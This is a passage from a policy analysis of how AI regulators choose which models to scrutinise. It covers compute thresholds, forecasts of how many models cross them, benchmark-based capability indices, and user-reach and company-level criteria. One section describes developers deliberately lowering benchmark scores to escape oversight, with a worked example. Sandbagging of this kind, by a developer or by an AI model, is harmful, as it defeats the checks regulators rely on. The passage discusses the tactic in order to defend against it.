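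Other entries on the list may not belong there. Nine have estimates between 1 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so close to the threshold that a modest error could change their status. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be about 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI raised the estimate to 1.0 × 10²⁵, which put the model on the list, because it scored better on tests than Inflection-2. Three more entries, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, generate video. Epoch AI included them partly because they produce better results than a Meta video model trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP, but they may not be general-purpose models in the Act's sense.

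### Capable models below the line

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of a capable model that falls below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold, counting only active parameters. DeepSeek then built the reasoning model R1 on V3 and released it in January 2025. Reinforcement learning probably brought the total to only about 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, not far behind the 77% scored by o1, one of the most capable models at the time. The threshold covers Inflection-2 but not R1, which is much more capable.

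The leading open-weight models of April 2026 were also below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, at least before post-training. On Thompson's figures, pre-training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so post-training that added just over 3% would have put it above the threshold. Kimi K2.6 was further below, at 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Moonshot AI would have had to add about 70% in post-training to reach the threshold. Yet Kimi K2.6 outscored Grok-3 on GPQA with roughly an eightieth of the compute.

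Kimi K2.6 is almost certainly more capable than any model that existed when the EU chose its compute threshold. If the threshold is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of capability, it misses this one. Whether this counts as a miss under the Act's relative standard is less clear, because the best closed models are more capable.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones by about four months overall, and AISI puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. If a threshold leads a regulator to test the first closed model with a dangerous capability, governments and defenders have roughly that long to prepare before anyone can download a similar one. The threshold can give this warning even if the open-weight model that follows falls below it. The lag is an average and may be longer after a sudden advance such as Claude Mythos Preview.

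Smaller models create a different problem. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, analysed more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. He also estimated that ten V100s, an older type of Nvidia data-centre chip, would be enough to run all the disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns he considered, using models of under 30 billion parameters. An attacker could buy these chips second-hand for thousands of dollars.

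Lowering the limits enough to stop such attacks would also affect a great deal of ordinary work. Puri found that typical commercial and academic tasks, such as predicting protein structures or transcribing calls, need more computation than any of the attacks he simulated. His estimates cover the compute used to run models, not to train them. He also acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that such small models can carry out these campaigns successfully. Supporters of compute thresholds generally accept that a rule aimed at the largest training runs is unlikely to prevent voice-cloning fraud.

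### How many models will cross a fixed line?

The number of false alarms will probably grow as large training runs become more common. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that developers will have released between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the range is 45 to 148, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90% intervals.

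They first project the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their central case. They then assume that 40% of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest received about 90% of training compute.

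The method reproduces past counts fairly well. It gives 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, compared with the 24 that Epoch AI found. Its forecast ranges for 2020 to 2023 also include all the actual counts. Kumar and Manning regard this as considerable evidence for their method, but it seems weaker than that because they had used data from the same years to set the method's parameters.

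These numbers could overstate the legal burden, because some of the models will never be available in the EU and others may not be general-purpose. They could also understate it, because the database behind the forecast covers only notable models, and because companies that substantially modify another developer's model may have duties of their own.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The next table compares it with the fixed threshold, using the yearly increases in their median totals. These increases are only a rough guide because they come from subtracting medians.

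| Year | New models above 10²⁵ FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest | Second group as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 14 | 64% |
| 2026 | 32 | 15 | 47% |
| 2027 | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| 2028 | 48 | 15 | 31% |

By 2028, about two-thirds of the new models above the EU's current threshold would have used less than a tenth of the largest model's training compute. If compute perfectly indicated which models are at the frontier, most of those would be false positives.

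The relative count stays stable because of how the forecast works. Suppose the largest model takes 16% of the year's training compute, near the middle of the assumed range, and models within a factor of ten of it take 90%. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average model in this group is 39% as large as the biggest one. The number of models is then

0.9 / (0.16 × 0.39) ≈ 14

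Total compute doesn't appear in this calculation, so its growth rate doesn't affect the result. The stable forecast therefore follows largely from the assumption that developers will keep dividing compute in the same way. In the historical data, the count varied between 7 and 19 a year from 2020 to 2023.

A relative threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses. Once Grok-3 became the largest known model, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would have moved to a tenth of that, 4.6 × 10²⁵. That is above Epoch AI's rough estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the same month, and far above the compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K2.6. A single very large training run would raise the threshold for every developer, even if it produced a mediocre model. A regulator would also need a reliable figure for the largest run, but most developers keep their training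 compute secret.

### What current rules measure

The EU uses a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the Commission can change it and can also designate models below it. As of late 2026, the Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Legislation in Illinois also includes a revenue test. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute figure as California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework would have used 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models faced export restrictions, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding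 the rule.

California's higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP avoids most of the false alarms on Epoch AI's 2025 list. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above it, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. But outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4.5 also exceeds the threshold, because estimates of its compute fall on both sides.

Some developers have used increases in compute to decide when to test their own models. OpenAI's first safety framework called for tests whenever effective compute doubled. Anthropic set a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind aimed for sixfold, and both also set time limits for improvements made after pre-training. If training compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency grows 3-fold, doubling takes about three months, a fourfold increase about seven and a sixfold increase about nine. These triggers don't go out of date as a fixed threshold does, because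 developers measure the increase from the last model they tested. However, only the developer can normally calculate effective compute, and a small amount of reasoning training can change a model's abilities without doubling its training compute.

Company frameworks now put more weight on capability thresholds. A developer tests whether a model can, for example, give serious help with a cyberattack, and adds safeguards if it can. Compute may still help developers decide when to start testing, but the test result determines which safeguards the model needs.

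### Should compute be the first filter?

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the most suitable measure currently available for deciding which models need scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, can be measured early and can be checked by outsiders. They would use a compute threshold to trigger notifications, model evaluations and risk assessments. The results of the evaluations and assessments, rather than the compute figure, would inform the choice of safeguards.

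An invented example shows how much work a first filter can save. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and ten have a dangerous capability. A compute threshold picks out 40 models, including eight of the ten; the other 32 are false alarms. Testers would find those eight with 40 evaluations. To find the remaining two, they would have to evaluate the other 960 models, or 480 for each one found.

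Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* uses this argument to defend smaller companies. If every developer had to test every new model for dangerous capabilities, many start-ups could not afford it, and most of the tests would find nothing. It supports using compute to look for risks that experts expect from more capable models but that nobody has yet seen, such as serious help in making a biological weapon. These capabilities should appear first in the largest models, so a regulator who watches the largest training runs has the best chance of finding them early.

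The article gives the example of a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below the compute expected for GPT-5. That example now looks weak, because GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5. A regulator who expected compute to keep rising and set the threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP would probably have missed GPT-5. A threshold well below the frontier, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, is safer because it leaves room for a leading developer to use several times less compute than expected, but it also produces more false alarms.

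The article anticipates part of this problem. It notes that reasoning models such as o1 could weaken the link between training compute and capability, and suggests that regulators could count reinforcement learning or inference compute as well. They could also cover any model as capable as those above the compute threshold. Some drafts of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, did this. Such a rule would cover R1, but only after someone had tested it.

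Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, is among the best-known critics of compute thresholds. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which summarises the evidence from her essay on the subject, questions whether more compute means more capability and whether more capability means more risk. It gives examples of small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which does better than Falcon 180B. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the compute used for the Llama model.

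This is a real counterexample, but much of the other evidence compares models by parameter count instead of compute, which can make compute look like a worse guide than it is.

The argument about risk is stronger. Cohere points out that a model's risk also depends on its training data, its safety training and where people use it, none of which a compute figure measures. An error does little damage in a search of a historical archive but could be serious in a summary of a hospital patient's notes. A fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it by improving their models in other ways, and it could draw safety staff away from harms that already occur, such as bias and misinformation.

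Heim and Koessler would accept much of this, since they don't want compute to determine the safeguards. Hooker's objections apply more strongly to a rule that treats models below the threshold as safe than to one that uses the threshold only to decide which models to test first, although the second rule still misses models like R1. Regulators can also use compute as a first filter and still have separate rules for hospitals or deepfakes.

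Cohere complained in July 2024 that few existing models reached the thresholds, so regulators might overlook the risks of current models. Less than a year later, Kumar and Manning warned that a fixed threshold could soon cover too many models. Cohere's proposal deals with both problems better than a fixed threshold does. It would cover models that score in the top percentiles on regularly updated benchmarks, with separate groups for different types of model.

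After vetoing SB 1047, the governor of California asked a group of academics to advise on these choices. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) distinguish four kinds of threshold, based on the developer's characteristics, the cost of development, the model's own properties or its effect on the public. They recommend choosing the kind that fits the rule's purpose, such as company size for a law meant to protect start-ups, or results from cyber tests for one meant to prevent cyberattacks.

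They find that compute has clear practical strengths: developers can estimate it early, it has accepted measurement methods, and outsiders may be able to check it. Outside checks matter because companies may otherwise decide that a law doesn't apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite a New York AI law that left companies to judge whether it covered them, and widespread non-compliance followed.

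They reach a similar conclusion to Heim and Koessler, but more reluctantly. They think regulators shouldn't use compute alone, and that compute, if used at all, may work best as a first filter that is easy to apply. They also want governments to be able to change the threshold or replace compute with another measure.

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts from universities, governments, companies and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, the experts agreed slightly that some thresholds should use training compute (0.28), but they were more divided on this than on any other statement (standard deviation 0.97).

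The experts agreed more strongly that compute should not be used alone to decide whether a risk is unacceptable (average 1.20) than that it should be used to identify models for further scrutiny (0.68). People in the private sector leaned slightly against using it to identify models (−0.17), while everyone else was in favour (0.79). Every private-sector average that Schuett and colleagues report in this comparison is a multiple of 1/12, which suggests that it included only about 12 people from companies.

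The survey took place in September and October 2024, before DeepSeek released R1 and just as OpenAI was introducing o1. Experts might be more sceptical of compute today. However, most of the disagreement was about whether compute is useful at all, and R1 doesn't settle that question. It shows that a compute filter can miss an important model, but regulators might still do better with the filter than without it.

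### Would a test of capability work better?

Regulators could instead measure capability directly. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, propose combining several benchmarks into one score. They take the weights from the first principal component of the results of more than 30 models. Their worked example uses four tests, with each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1:

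score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH Level 5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

A regulator then chooses a reference model and compares new models with it. In the example, the reference is GPT-4o, which scores 0.99.

This index would catch the models that the compute threshold misses. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. If R1 had matched GPT-4o on the other three tests, its GPQA result would have raised its index score to about 1.76. On the same assumption, Kimi K2.6 would have an index score of about 2.38.

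The index is also cheap. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark as too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days to set up and run. This weakens Transformer's argument about the burden on start-ups. That argument applies to full tests for dangerous capabilities, but a few inexpensive benchmarks could be the first filter instead, much as Fernandez Llorca and colleagues proposed.

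Developers might try to score badly on purpose. They could train a model to fail certain questions, or run the tests with poor tools and instructions. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the regulator specify exactly how to run each test, ban training on the test questions and possibly keep some questions secret. If the regulator obtained a much better result with the same method, its result would replace the developer's. The researchers also expect reputation to discourage cheating, since a low score makes a product look weak.

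Under this proposal, a developer could avoid regulation by weakening its model on only one test. To save money, developers would begin with MMLU-Pro alone, and a model that scored below 65% would need no further tests. Suppose a model can score 75% on MMLU-Pro, 55% on GPQA, 65% on MATH Level 5 and 90% on HumanEval. Its index is 1.78, well above GPT-4o's. If the developer lowered the MMLU-Pro score to 64%, the index would still be 1.49, but nobody would calculate it because the model would already be exempt. Random checks by the regulator on exempt models would make this much riskier for the developer.

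Reputation offers less protection if a developer can give the regulator a weakened version of a model and sell a stronger one. The regulator should therefore test the version that customers use, and retest it after major updates.

The benchmarks also go out of date quickly. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought in 2025 that HumanEval might already be too easy to distinguish between the leading models, and they recommend reviewing the tests, the reference model and the threshold every six months. By 2026, a threshold based on GPT-4o would cover many models. Raising it as the leading models improve would exempt models whose capabilities hadn't changed, just as a relative compute threshold would.

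A general index has two other limits that regular updates can't remove. It can miss a narrow dangerous skill, and unlike a compute figure, it isn't available before training.

### Counting users or regulating companies

A Joint Research Centre study led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy proposes measuring a model's reach by counting the people who interact directly with it. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, developers would report their user numbers to the European AI Office every month. Those with only a few thousand users would be exempt, while models used by millions could face extra oversight. Most companies already collect these figures, so the cost of reporting them should be modest.

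A threshold based on reach, or the number of people who use a model, would cover a popular model of ordinary ability that a compute or capability threshold might miss. This is useful for harms that grow with the number of conversations, such as bias or political persuasion. But a model has no users until it is released, so reach gives no advance warning. It would also miss a very capable model that only a dozen attackers used. Developers of open-weight models may not know how many people use them, since anyone can run a copy. CADE adds that using reach would bring more companies under the rules and that regulators would need new expertise in how models affect society.

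The AI Act's criteria for designating a model already include its reach. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users there.

A law could regulate the companies that develop advanced AI instead of individual models. Companies last longer than models, and a company-wide rule could cover internal models, frequent updates and safety procedures. The regulator wouldn't have to decide whether each new version was a separate model. A developer also couldn't avoid regulation by dividing its compute among several smaller models or distilling a large one.

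It is difficult to choose which companies to include. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures such as the number of employees, because small companies can develop influential and potentially dangerous models. They give DeepSeek as an example, and note that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by such measures. General measures could also include a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. The oil company Aramco has a model on Epoch AI's list, trained with an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and would exceed almost any revenue threshold because of its oil sales. Spending on AI research would be a better measure than total revenue, but it would be harder to check and would still miss developers who achieve a lot with little money.

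California avoids the Aramco problem by requiring both a large model and large revenue before its heavier duties apply. Requiring both reduces false alarms but adds misses, because a model is exempt if it fails either test. Its compute alone would exempt R1, whatever DeepSeek's revenue. The EU's combination has the opposite effect, because a model can qualify through either its compute or designation by the Commission. The Commission could therefore still include R1 or Kimi K2.6, but it would first have to notice and assess the model, and by then people would already have downloaded the parameters.
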